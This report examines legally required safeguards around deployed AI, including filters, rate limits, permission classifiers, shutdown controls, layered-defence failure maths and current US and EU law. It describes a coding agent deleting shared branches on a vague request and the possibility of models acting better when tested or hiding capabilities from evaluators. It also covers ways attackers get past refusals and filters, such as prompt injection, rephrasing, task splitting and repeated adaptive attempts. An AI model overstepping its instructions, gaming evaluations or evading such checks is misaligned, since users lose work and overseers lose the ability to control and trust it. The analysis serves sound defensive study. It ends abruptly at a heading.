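# Legally required safeguards around deployed AI systems: filters, limits and shutdown controls

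## What a required safety layer is

Legally required safeguards are controls that a law obliges a company to put around an AI model once people are using it. They include filters on what users may ask and what the system may answer, limits on how fast and how much anyone can use it, and the means to shut it down. These controls do not change the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour and that its developer sets by training it on large amounts of data.

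The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science guided by more than 100 experts, found that most risk management is still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to make some practices legal requirements. It describes the available technical safeguards as useful but imperfect.

### One request, from account to log

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's incident log. A programmer asks Claude Code, the company's AI coding agent, to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on code, and remote branches are stored on a server that colleagues may share. The agent lists the remote branches, selects some by matching their names and issues a command to delete them. The programmer may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

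Several controls apply between the programmer's request and the deletion of the branches. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) catalogues twenty mechanisms for governing AI at the point of use, based on the documentation of four large vendors. All four vendors first check the account, which ties the request to a known customer, but they don't run the full identity checks that financial regulation requires. They then apply a rate limit, which caps the number of requests in a given time. Anthropic's lowest tier allows 50 a minute.

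An input filter then inspects the text before the model receives it. For agents, *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists stored memory and tool results among the inputs to inspect, along with what the user types, because an attacker can plant instructions in a web page that the agent will read (a "prompt injection"). The sentence about branches would pass any sensible input filter, since nothing in it is harmful.

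The model receives the sentence together with a system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions. Its training could lead it to refuse, but in this example it proposes a command.

At this point the tool permissions apply. *AgentWall* (2026) places them between model output and machine action, which text filters do not directly cover. *Agentao* (2026) expresses the check as a function that takes the tool, the command's arguments, the session state and the written policy, and returns "allow", "prompt" (ask a person) or "deny". Certain hard prohibitions run before the ordinary rules, so a broad permission in those rules cannot override them. Claude Code's auto mode lets through a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as file searches, as well as edits inside the project folder. Everything else, including the deletion, goes to a classifier, a model that sorts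 cases into categories. Anthropic designed it to block this deletion because the request was vague and the action irreversible. A sandbox, a sealed environment for the agent, can further limit what a permitted command can reach.

An output filter checks an agent's reply before it reaches the user. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) treats it as the final enforcement point, able to block a bad reply even after an attack has influenced the agent. The filter can't stop the agent from deleting the branches, because the agent reports the deletion only after they are gone. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) gives the same reason for preferring checks before an action to filters after it.

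The provider keeps a log. According to Ansari, OpenAI retains its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default. The provider may also have a shutdown control that suspends or revokes the whole deployment.

### The definition, and three questions people run together

A safeguard layer is a control placed around an AI model that can block, slow or stop it without changing the model. One practical test is whether the control would remain if the operator replaced the model. Rate limits, permission rules and filters would remain, while the old model's trained habit of refusing would be lost. The control must also be able to intervene, so a log is not a safeguard layer, although the layers depend on it. Ansari makes the same distinction between monitoring, which produces evidence, and enforcement, which constrains the system.

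Bengio and colleagues distinguish safeguards built into a model from external ones that act during deployment. Developers can build in safeguards, which the paper describes as "baked into the model parameters", by training the model to refuse harmful requests or by removing dangerous material from its training data.

Controls also differ in how they decide. A non-learned control applies rules, lists or thresholds that people wrote, while a learned one relies on patterns acquired in training, as the model does. A learned control can still sit entirely outside the model.

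A safety control is required when a law or regulation imposes a duty to have it, backed by a penalty or by refusal of permission to operate. A voluntary control can therefore become required without any technical change.

Laws seldom distinguish between learned and non-learned filters. Ansari's catalogue, written with regulators in mind, also groups trained classifiers and fixed rule sets as one mechanism, output filtering. A company with a duty to filter can therefore usually meet it with either. The discussion here is mainly about non-learned filters and includes learned ones for comparison, since an operator would often install those instead.

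### Hard cases

A keyword list is easy to recognize as a safety layer because people wrote it and it sits outside the model. Its faults are also easy to see. Anthropic concedes of its own list of risky permissions that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

A trained classifier used as a filter counts as outside the model and learned, even when people wrote the policy it applies. In *Persona Guardrail*, operators list permitted and forbidden behaviour, and a language model judges whether a reply matches the lists. People can inspect the lists, but the judgement comes from training, so the control as a whole counts as learned. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses a linear probe as its first stage, a very small classifier that reads the model's internal activity. The probe still counts as outside the model because it only reads this activity and doesn't change any weights.

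A system prompt is a request to the model that the operator wants to control. It works only as far as the model follows it and cannot block anything, so it is not a safeguard layer. It resembles one because people write it and it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

A human reviewer is outside the model and is hard to class as either learned or non-learned. The rule that holds a command until somebody answers is non-learned, but the answer depends on human judgement, which can be poor. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among routine permission prompts. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the company's classifier blocked 937. Testers stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify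 making its classifier the default, and the testers were not working on their own code, which may have made them careless. Still, the decline over a session fits what Bengio and colleagues describe as automation bias, the tendency to trust a system more than it deserves.

A company's own usage cap sits outside the model, is not learned, and is voluntary. The company may have set it for billing or to share out capacity, but it slows the system either way. Its strength as a safeguard depends on how easily it can be raised. Anthropic's Tier 4 customers may send 4,000 requests a minute, eighty times the lowest tier's allowance, and OpenAI ties its tiers to how much a customer has paid. A cap that rises with spending is a weak safeguard against anyone with money, so a legal mandate would have to fix the cap or the conditions for raising it.

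### Miss rate and false-alarm rate

Any control that sorts cases into permitted and forbidden can go wrong in two directions. The miss rate is the share of harmful cases that it lets through:

miss rate = harmful cases let through ÷ all harmful cases

The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it blocks or interrupts:

false-alarm rate = harmless cases blocked ÷ all harmless cases

Engineers usually call these the false-negative and false-positive rates. Anthropic published both for the first version of its Claude Code classifier, using 10,000 tool calls by its own employees and 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The counts below are calculated from those percentages.

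| | Blocked | Let through | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | about 43 | about 9 | 52 | 17% missed |
| Harmless actions | about 40 | about 9,960 | 10,000 | 0.4% false alarms |

The two rates have different denominators, so most blocks can be false alarms even when the classifier stops only 0.4% of harmless actions. Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful. Among 100,000 actions, the classifier would stop 83 of the 100 harmful ones and about 400 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so roughly five blocks in six would be false alarms.

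Reducing the share of harmful actions a classifier misses tends to increase the share of harmless ones it blocks. The classifier runs in two stages, a quick one that errs towards blocking and a slower one that rechecks whatever the first flagged. The quick stage alone missed 6.6% of the harmful actions and blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the slower stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Anthropic chose the two-stage version because constant interruption drives users to switch the checks off. A hospital or a power company might choose differently with the same software.

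Every such layer is imperfect because harmful and harmless cases overlap. Sending code to a server, for example, is routine if the server belongs to the team but a leak if it is public. A filter could avoid all misses by blocking everything, or all false alarms by blocking nothing, but any useful filter makes some errors of both kinds. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the dangerous operation but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* reports false positives and negatives in guardrails generally, and attributes them to unclear security criteria. Better products have lower error rates but still make some errors, so it makes sense to ask a vendor what the rates are and on which cases they were measured.

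The measured miss rate depends heavily on the choice of cases. The 17% figure comes from only 52 harmful actions, so its standard 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. On 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data, the same classifier missed 5.7%. A later version missed 7% of a set of attacks built by the testing firm Apollo Research, and Anthropic warns against reading that as the rate on real traffic. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a test by researchers at HKUST and ETH Zurich, with tasks that varied in how precisely the user had specified the job. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 harmful actions, or 81%, and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones. The account is second-hand and an AI model did much of the labelling, so the exact figure deserves some caution. Still, quoting only the 5.7% would give a very incomplete picture of how often the classifier misses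 harmful actions.

Deliberate attacks complicate the measurement further because attackers try again. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) put the success rate of sophisticated attackers at about 50% when they had ten attempts. The attempts are not quite independent, but if they were, a success rate of under 7% per attempt would produce that result.

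### Why put a control outside the model

Deployed AI systems need other safeguards because developers cannot yet train a model to refuse every harmful request and no others. Bengio and colleagues report that developers still cannot fully prevent even well-known and overtly harmful behaviour, such as giving instructions for crimes. Users have sometimes got around refusals by rephrasing a request, splitting it into innocent-looking steps or putting it in a language that is rare in the training data. Whether a model refuses can also depend on chance. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) links inconsistent refusals to the random seed and to temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into an answer.

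Refusal training has improved. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and the company also uses system-level classifiers and offline detection. *AgentTrust* (2026) argues for an external check on engineering grounds: the check catches mistakes that the trained model still makes, and it can be added without retraining the model. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on new data, can remove trained refusals, but Ansari notes that controls on the platform can persist.

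The outside layer can be a learned model, but a written rule has the advantage that an inspector can read it. Given the permission policy and the command, anyone can work out whether the system should have allowed the deletion and which line decided it, and can run the same case next year to see if the answer has changed. Inspectors can't read a classifier with billions of weights in this way, so they have to rely on test results. Simple rules are narrow, however. *AgentTrust* criticizes existing guardrails based on keyword or classifier conditions because they do not reason about sequences of steps or disguised commands.

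An outside layer also depends on the operator to run it, which costs money. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) measured 23.7% more computing for one pair of learned filters, and a 0.38% rise in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations. Ansari finds that the available mechanisms are ready for use only where the operator cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. A legal duty can push an operator who would rather save the money to run the layer, but it does much less about someone who downloads a model's weights and runs it at home without a filter.

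## How several imperfect layers combine

Operators seldom rely on a single safeguard. The request to delete old branches met several, each of which lets some harm through. In this arrangement, which engineers call defence in depth, one safeguard can catch what another misses. Bengio and colleagues reported in late 2025 that AI developers were adopting it, with safeguards in training, at deployment and in later monitoring, and with society's ability to absorb harm as the last layer.

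The argument for defence in depth has three premises: each layer catches some harm, the layers fail on different cases, and adding a layer doesn't weaken the existing ones. If all three hold, harm gets through only when every layer misses the same case, which should be rare. How rare depends mostly on the second premise, which people often assume without measuring.

### From Swiss cheese to arithmetic

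The best-known model of layered defences is the Swiss cheese model of the psychologist James Reason. Each defence is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) show how much the chance of this depends on whether the defences fail independently. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed on the same occasions. Dung and Mai were mainly discussing ways to train AI systems, but the same arithmetic applies to filters.

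Engineers at chemical plants and refineries calculate the combined effect of several safeguards using layer-of-protection analysis. They estimate how often a dangerous event starts and multiply that frequency by the probability that each protective layer fails when needed. Suppose a pressure surge occurs once in 10 years, an automatic cut-off fails one time in 10 and a relief valve fails one time in 100. The vessel should then burst about once in 10,000 years, and the engineers compare that with the frequency they will tolerate. The failure probabilities assume that somebody tests the equipment regularly, because a stuck valve otherwise goes unnoticed until it has to open.

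A layer counts in the analysis only if it is independent of the event that started the problem and of the other layers. An alarm that reads the same sensor as the cut-off does not count as a separate layer, because a broken sensor would disable both. Two international standards formally address this concern. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general. IEC 61511 applies to the process industries and includes requirements for preventing common-cause failures between protection layers, in which a single fault or circumstance defeats several layers at once.

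Microchip, a chip maker, lists four ways to keep the elements of a safety system independent in its safety documentation. The elements should reach the same result by different approaches and use different types of equipment. They should not share parts or support services, such as a power supply, whose failure would endanger all of them, and they should not share procedures for operation, maintenance or testing. The last two would be hard to meet for most AI safeguards, since one engineering team typically runs them all on one platform.

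### What one more layer adds

The first premise, that each layer catches something, can fail. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven safeguards around two small, older language models and attacked them. One safeguard, which looked for unusual text, blocked nothing at its chosen setting. Another blocked every prompt from one kind of attack but none from a second kind, so an operator who had tested it only against the first would have thought it perfect.

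A layer can also work well and still add nothing to the layers already in place. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested this on 1,119 actions proposed by AI agents, 560 of which should be blocked. The safeguards were a rule layer of 174 text patterns and four "judges", language models that ruled on each action. Extra patterns for cloud computing cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth, but they caught nothing that a group of three judges had let through, because the judges already stopped nearly all of the same cases. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions, but it caught two or three that each group of three judges had failed to block outright.

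The useful measure of a new layer is the number of harmful cases it catches that the existing layers miss. Vendors usually quote their product's miss rate on its own, which can overstate or understate what the product adds. Both figures treat each case as either stopped or missed, but real layers sometimes stop only part of a harm, as Citigroup's controls did with a mistaken share order in 2022.

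### The joint miss rate

The joint miss rate is the share of harmful cases that every layer lets through. For three layers it is always

joint miss rate = P(1 misses) × P(2 misses, given that 1 missed) × P(3 misses, given that 1 and 2 missed)

The second and third terms are conditional miss rates. Each is the share of cases a layer misses among those that got past the earlier layers, which are the only cases where its decision matters. If misses by earlier layers give no information about whether a later one will miss, the layers are independent, and the formula is the product of their ordinary miss rates. Three independent layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Out of 10,000 harmful requests, 1,000 get past the first layer, 100 get past the second and 10 get past the third.

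A layer usually misses a larger share of the harmful requests that got past earlier layers than of harmful requests in general, because those that get through tend to be the hard ones. Suppose 90% of harmful requests are easy to recognize and each of three layers misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each layer misses 55% of those. Each layer then misses 10% of all harmful requests. But the second layer misses about 33% of what gets past the first, and the third misses about 52% of what gets past both. Together they miss 1.7%, seventeen times the 0.1% given by multiplying the three 10% rates, even though the layers share no parts and make their errors independently on any given request. Yang credits Eckhardt and Lee, who studied software reliability, with showing that differences in difficulty alone are enough to make separately built programs fail together.

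Yang's measurements include one pair of layers whose misses were nearly independent and one pair whose misses were correlated. The written rules missed 13.4% of harmful actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If those misses were independent, both layers would miss the same action 1.4% of the time, and the measured rate was 1.3%, or 7 cases in 560. A second judge also missed 10.5%. Independence would give the two judges a joint miss rate of 1.1%, but the measured rate was 5.2%. Of the actions the first judge missed, the rules missed 12%, close to their usual rate, while the second judge missed 49%.

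Alotaibi and Ahmed give the general formula for two layers that examine the same input, with miss rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

joint miss rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is zero when the misses are independent and about 0.43 for Yang's two judges. At that correlation, the second judge still caught about half of what the first let through, though this is much less than its own 10.5% miss rate would suggest.

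Two judges can make the same mistakes even when they come from different companies. When Yang paired judges based on OpenAI and DeepSeek models, the pair performed like about 1.3 independent layers, in the same range as pairs from a single vendor. A rule layer plus a judge performed like roughly two. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also describes the number of providers as a weak guide to independence, because models from different companies pick the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. The problem may grow as models improve, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

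Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson, published in 1986, in which different people independently wrote programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the same difficult parts. In a recent repeat with code from twelve AI models, combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

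The good result for rules plus a judge comes from a single-author preprint, and many of the test cases came from the project that built the rules. On a set of cloud and identity cases that the rules did not cover, they missed 53%, so even if their misses had been fully independent of the judge's, they would have let through about half of what the judge missed. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every layer missed most cases, the rule-and-judge pairs were only about midway between independent misses and completely overlapping ones.

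### The beta factor

Safety engineers use a simple measure, the beta factor (β), to include shared failures in their calculations. It is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause and disable the whole group. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits it to Fleming and describes it as still the default common-cause model in standards such as IEC 61508.

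Take the three layers that each miss 10%, and suppose that a tenth of each layer's misses come from a shared cause, so β is 10%. The shared cause then defeats all three layers in 1% of harmful cases. Each layer misses another 9% for reasons of its own, and those misses coincide in about 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09, or 0.07%, of cases. The joint miss rate is about 1.1%, eleven times the figure for independent layers. In general, for *n* layers that each miss a share *p*,

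joint miss rate ≈ β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]ⁿ

| Share of misses from a common cause (β) | Three layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.20% | 0.11% |
| 5% | 0.59% | 0.51% |
| 10% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 20% | 2.05% | 2.00% |
| 50% | 5.01% | 5.00% |

A fourth layer cuts the joint miss rate tenfold if the layers are independent, but by only about 6% if 10% of each layer's misses come from a cause that all the layers share (β = 10%). An operator with three layers therefore gains far more by removing a shared cause than by buying another product exposed to it.

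β is hard to estimate. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* gives 1% to 10% as the usual range for well-designed redundant equipment, and treats 20% as poor separation and 50% as a stress case. Nuclear engineers sometimes estimate β from a checklist. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) describes one where engineers grade a system in eight categories, add up the points and divide by 51,000. The worst grade in every category gives a β of 30%, and the same calculation with the best grades gives 0.1%.

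None of these values carries over safely to AI filters. The method in an annex to IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) covers hardware-related common causes, while a gap in a word list or a classifier's blind spot is a design fault. Yang's two judges would need a β of about 46%, close to the stress case, to produce their joint miss rate. The model is also crude, because it assumes that a common cause defeats every layer, when a real one might defeat two out of three. The alpha-factor model instead gives a separate probability to each number of simultaneous failures. But *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) points out that engineers generally have plenty of data on how often a component fails and very little on how often several fail together. An operator who has tested each filter separately is likely to have the same problem.

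### Common causes in AI systems

Some common causes are easy to find by asking what two layers both depend on. For example, an operator might use the same vendor's word list to check both requests and answers. A harmful term missing from the list passes both checks, so the second check adds no protection against that term.

Age limits, caps on each customer's use and account suspensions all depend on knowing who the customer is. If the identity system treats one person as fifty customers, that person gets fifty allowances, and suspending one account leaves the other forty-nine active.

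A single cloud account may hold the filters, the logs and the shutdown control. An outage or a stolen administrator password could then disable all three at once. The operator would be unable to stop the system when its filters failed, even if the safety plan relied on the shutdown control as a backup.

Layers that share no equipment can still fail together because of language. A team may write its word list in English, test its classifier mainly on English and employ reviewers who read only English. A request in a language that none of them handles gets past all three. The model's trained refusals may not stop it either, since they have the same weakness.

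The last example of a shared weakness is organizational. If one team can switch off every safeguard, a single decision can remove them all, even if the layers use completely different technology. The team may do this in good faith, for example during a busy launch when complaints about blocked customers are piling up.

### An attacker who learns

Layer-of-protection analysis suits accidental events like pressure surges, but an attacker chooses when to act and can change the next attempt after each refusal. A joint miss rate of 0.1% is an average over some set of harmful cases. An attacker can try requests outside that set and needs only one that every layer misses.

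Repeated attempts can get past safeguards even when each attempt is unlikely to succeed. If each has a 0.1% chance, 1,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. The chance is higher if attackers learn from their failures, because their attempts shift towards the cases that the layers miss. Getting past three independent layers that each stop 90% of attempts would take about 1,000 tries on average. If an attacker could somehow overcome the layers one at a time and keep the progress made on each, the average would fall to about 30, because the tries needed for each layer would be added (10 + 10 + 10) instead of multiplied (10 × 10 × 10).

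Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, argued that the probability methods used for reliability also apply to security. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude from this work that the attacker is the common cause of failure, since an attacker can look for any weakness the layers share. Alotaibi and Ahmed's own results show how much the measured success rate depends on the attack. The strongest of the seven safeguards, a classifier, cut one attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, but a different attack with a thirtieth of the search effort succeeded against it 19% of the time.

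Yang's tests did not include an attacker who adapted, and Yang warns against counting rules plus a judge as two layers of protection against someone who targets what both miss. An operator can still make it slower and harder for an attacker to learn by not revealing which layer caused a refusal and by capping the number of attempts. But neither measure makes the layers fail independently, which multiplying their miss rates assumes.

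### False alarms add up

If any layer can block a request, the false alarms of all the layers count. For three independent layers with false-alarm rates *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃,

combined false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)(1 − *f*₃)

Three layers that each block 5% of harmless requests together block 14.3% if their errors are independent, but only 5% if they all block the same ones. Layers that miss different harmful requests catch more harm together, but they also interrupt more people if they block different harmless requests.

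An operator can instead require layers to agree before blocking anything. The table shows the results for three independent layers that each miss 10% of harmful requests and block 5% of harmless ones.

| Rule for blocking | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one layer objects | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| At least two object | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three object | 27.1% | 0.01% |

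Requiring two layers to agree before intervening may make sense where an interruption causes serious disruption and a single miss is tolerable. It is a bad choice for irreversible harms.

Real combinations can perform worse than the formula predicts. Alotaibi and Ahmed set four of their safeguards to block 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions. Measuring the safeguards one at a time, they estimated that the full set would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%. Wherever the comparison was precise enough to tell, the separate measurements also understated how many attacks got through. One likely reason is that some safeguards change the prompt before the next one receives it, so adding a layer can alter how the others perform, contrary to the third premise of defence in depth.

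People can also break the premise. Constant interruptions can drive users to switch checks off or approve commands less carefully, so adding a layer with many false alarms can weaken or disable the older layers. A team may also set its filter more loosely when it knows another filter follows.

Some layers depend on a person who may not be available. One of Yang's judges returned "review" for 47 of the 560 harmful actions, passing the decision to a human. The judge misses 1.4% of the harmful actions if someone is available to stop those 47, and 9.8% if nobody is.

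### Design rules

An operator choosing a second safeguard should prefer one that works differently from the first, even if a more similar product has a lower miss rate. The obvious choice is to pair a learned classifier with written rules, provided the rules cover the kind of harm at issue. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes separating safeguards across mechanisms, models and organisations, and including some written as program code. *Modelling common cause failures of large digital I&C systems* (2014), a study of nuclear plant controls, notes that diversity reduces common-cause failures but never eliminates them.

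Giving the layers separate owners addresses causes of failure that technology can't. People responsible for sales or the model's performance should not be able to switch off every layer, and disabling two layers should require two people who report to different managers. This slows the response when a faulty filter blocks everyone, so each owner needs somebody on call.

Layers should not share credentials. The password or key that changes a filter should not also open the logs or control the shutdown. The shutdown control should still work when the main cloud account and identity system are unavailable. Separate keys in the same account help only partly if one administrator can reset them all.

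An operator should claim no more independence between layers than tests have shown. The joint miss rate can't exceed that of the best single layer on the same cases, so the operator should use that layer's rate unless there is evidence for a lower one. Getting that evidence requires running every layer on the same harmful cases, in the order used in service, and counting the cases that pass them all. An operator needs about 3,000 representative cases with no joint misses to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. Yang found 7 joint misses in 560 cases, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.5% to 2.6%. Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but still concluded that "Independence was not established."

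Such a result also goes out of date when a layer changes, which may happen without notice. For one of Yang's judges, the service ran 50 of 112 batches on a different model version from the one requested. In 36 of those batches, the only sign was a log field recording the model used.

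## What a law can demand, and whether it should

If an operator can miss a change in its own safeguards, a government inspector is even less likely to notice it. Laws that require safeguards around AI systems therefore need to impose duties that someone outside the company can check. A law can require a company to install a specific device, achieve a stated result, write and follow a plan, or obey an official's order. The main laws on advanced AI rely mostly on plans, so each company decides how good its safeguards will be.

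### Four forms of duty

Scholars of regulation sort rules by which stage of a company's work they govern. In *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer separate rules about equipment and conduct (which regulators call design standards), rules about outcomes (performance standards) and rules about planning (management-based standards). Orders fall outside this scheme because an official issues them case by case.

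A design standard for coding agents might require every agent to pass its commands through a filter before they run. An inspector can check this quickly by looking for the filter and sending it a forbidden command. But a filter as useless as the detector of unusual text in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests could satisfy a law that required only a filter. Governments already impose similar duties on online platforms. Global Network Initiative's *"Hard" Governance in AI Deployment* cites the UK's Online Safety Act, which mandates "proactive technologies" for moderating content, and a Vietnamese rule that platforms use AI to find and remove "toxic content". China has a standard for filtering what chatbots receive and produce.

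A performance standard would set a limit, for example that a filter may miss no more than 10% of harmful actions. An inspector would have to test the filter, and the result would depend on the test cases. Claude Code's classifier would pass this example standard if tested on Anthropic's artificial data leaks, but fail if tested on Anthropic's real cases. The law would also need a limit on false alarms, or a company could comply by blocking nearly everything.

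Companies can also design products to behave better when tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run their full pollution controls only then. An AI system might do something similar without its maker intending it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists, among the difficulties of managing AI risk, the possibility that a model could conceal dangerous capabilities from its evaluators.

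Coglianese and Lazer recommend management-based standards where companies differ widely and regulators can't easily measure outcomes, conditions that broadly apply to AI. Under these standards, an inspector checks that a company has a plan, that the plan covers the required subjects and that the company's records match it. A company can comply without making anyone safer, either by writing down what it already does or by making promises that are almost impossible to break. Still, Lori Bennear found in 2007 that American factories legally required to plan cuts in toxic chemicals reduced their releases more than other factories did. But those factories reported their releases in pounds, and AI has no agreed equivalent measure.

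A shutdown order is the easiest requirement to check, because the system either stopped or kept running. However, a company could suspend the model named in the order while running a nearly identical version. An order also has no effect until someone issues it, and an unprepared company may be unable to comply in time. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the US Congress, therefore combines emergency orders with a duty to build the means to obey them.

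### Where current law stands

The status of the main measures in late November 2026 was as follows.

| Measure | Main form of duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Plan, plus a result without a number | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Plan | Published in July 2025; voluntary route to meeting binding duties |
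| California's SB 53 | Plan | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Plan | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Plan | Signed on 29 September 2026; no legal force |

The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring. Article 9 requires the provider to run a risk-management process throughout the system's life, which includes identifying risks, adopting measures against them and judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Article 15 requires a result, an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it sets no number and mentions backup and fail-safe plans only as possible ways to achieve robustness. Article 14 comes closer to specifying a device, because it provides for a means of stopping the system.

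None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Act set August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Omnibus, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. It moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). When the European Commission proposed the delay, it said the technical standards meant to spell out the duties were late.

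General-purpose models, which can serve many different uses, have been subject to separate duties since August 2025. The most capable of them count as posing "systemic risk", and their providers must assess and reduce that risk. Stelling and colleagues explain that a provider can demonstrate compliance by signing the EU's code of practice and giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework (a company policy on identifying, assessing and reducing severe risks) that meets the code's criteria. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties also bind companies that don't sign.

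California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A California Assembly committee analysis noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards for these frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach, arguing that companies hold much of the relevant expertise and that premature rules could entrench bad policy. Under this approach, companies design the measures and disclose their evidence, and the government checks their claims.

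Checking compliance is the weaker part of California's SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the state Attorney General's suspicions. California has since passed laws on who may audit AI companies, but Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* notes that they do not require any company to be audited.

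SB 53 may have changed little at companies that were already the most careful. Anthropic describes much of the framework it wrote for the law as an evolution of practices it had followed for years. But a developer now risks a fine of up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what would count as a breach.

New York's RAISE Act is similar. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million have its fullest duties. They must publish a framework, review it every year and regularly send the state summaries of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) puts the threshold for catastrophe at death or serious injury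 to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act looked stricter when the governor signed it in December 2025 than it did a year later. Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026) described a duty about results, a ban on deploying any frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The National Law Review's later list of the main requirements includes no such ban, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* puts the maximum penalties at $1 million and $3 million. For a company just above the revenue threshold, those are 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the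 same pattern across American states, where the most demanding bills failed and modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

This could change in either direction. On 18 November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations, not yet law, that the state set baseline standards itself, require independent testing and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. The White House has proposed that federal law override state AI laws. In July, AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026) listed that proposal as not enacted.

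The White House accord covers much of the same ground, but it is not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* confirms. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Each company promises to run internal controls, have an internal team check them, work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The promise of outside assessment goes beyond what SB 53 requires, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord's text, published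 in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, leaves room for a later mandate, saying that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations."

### How precise the plans are

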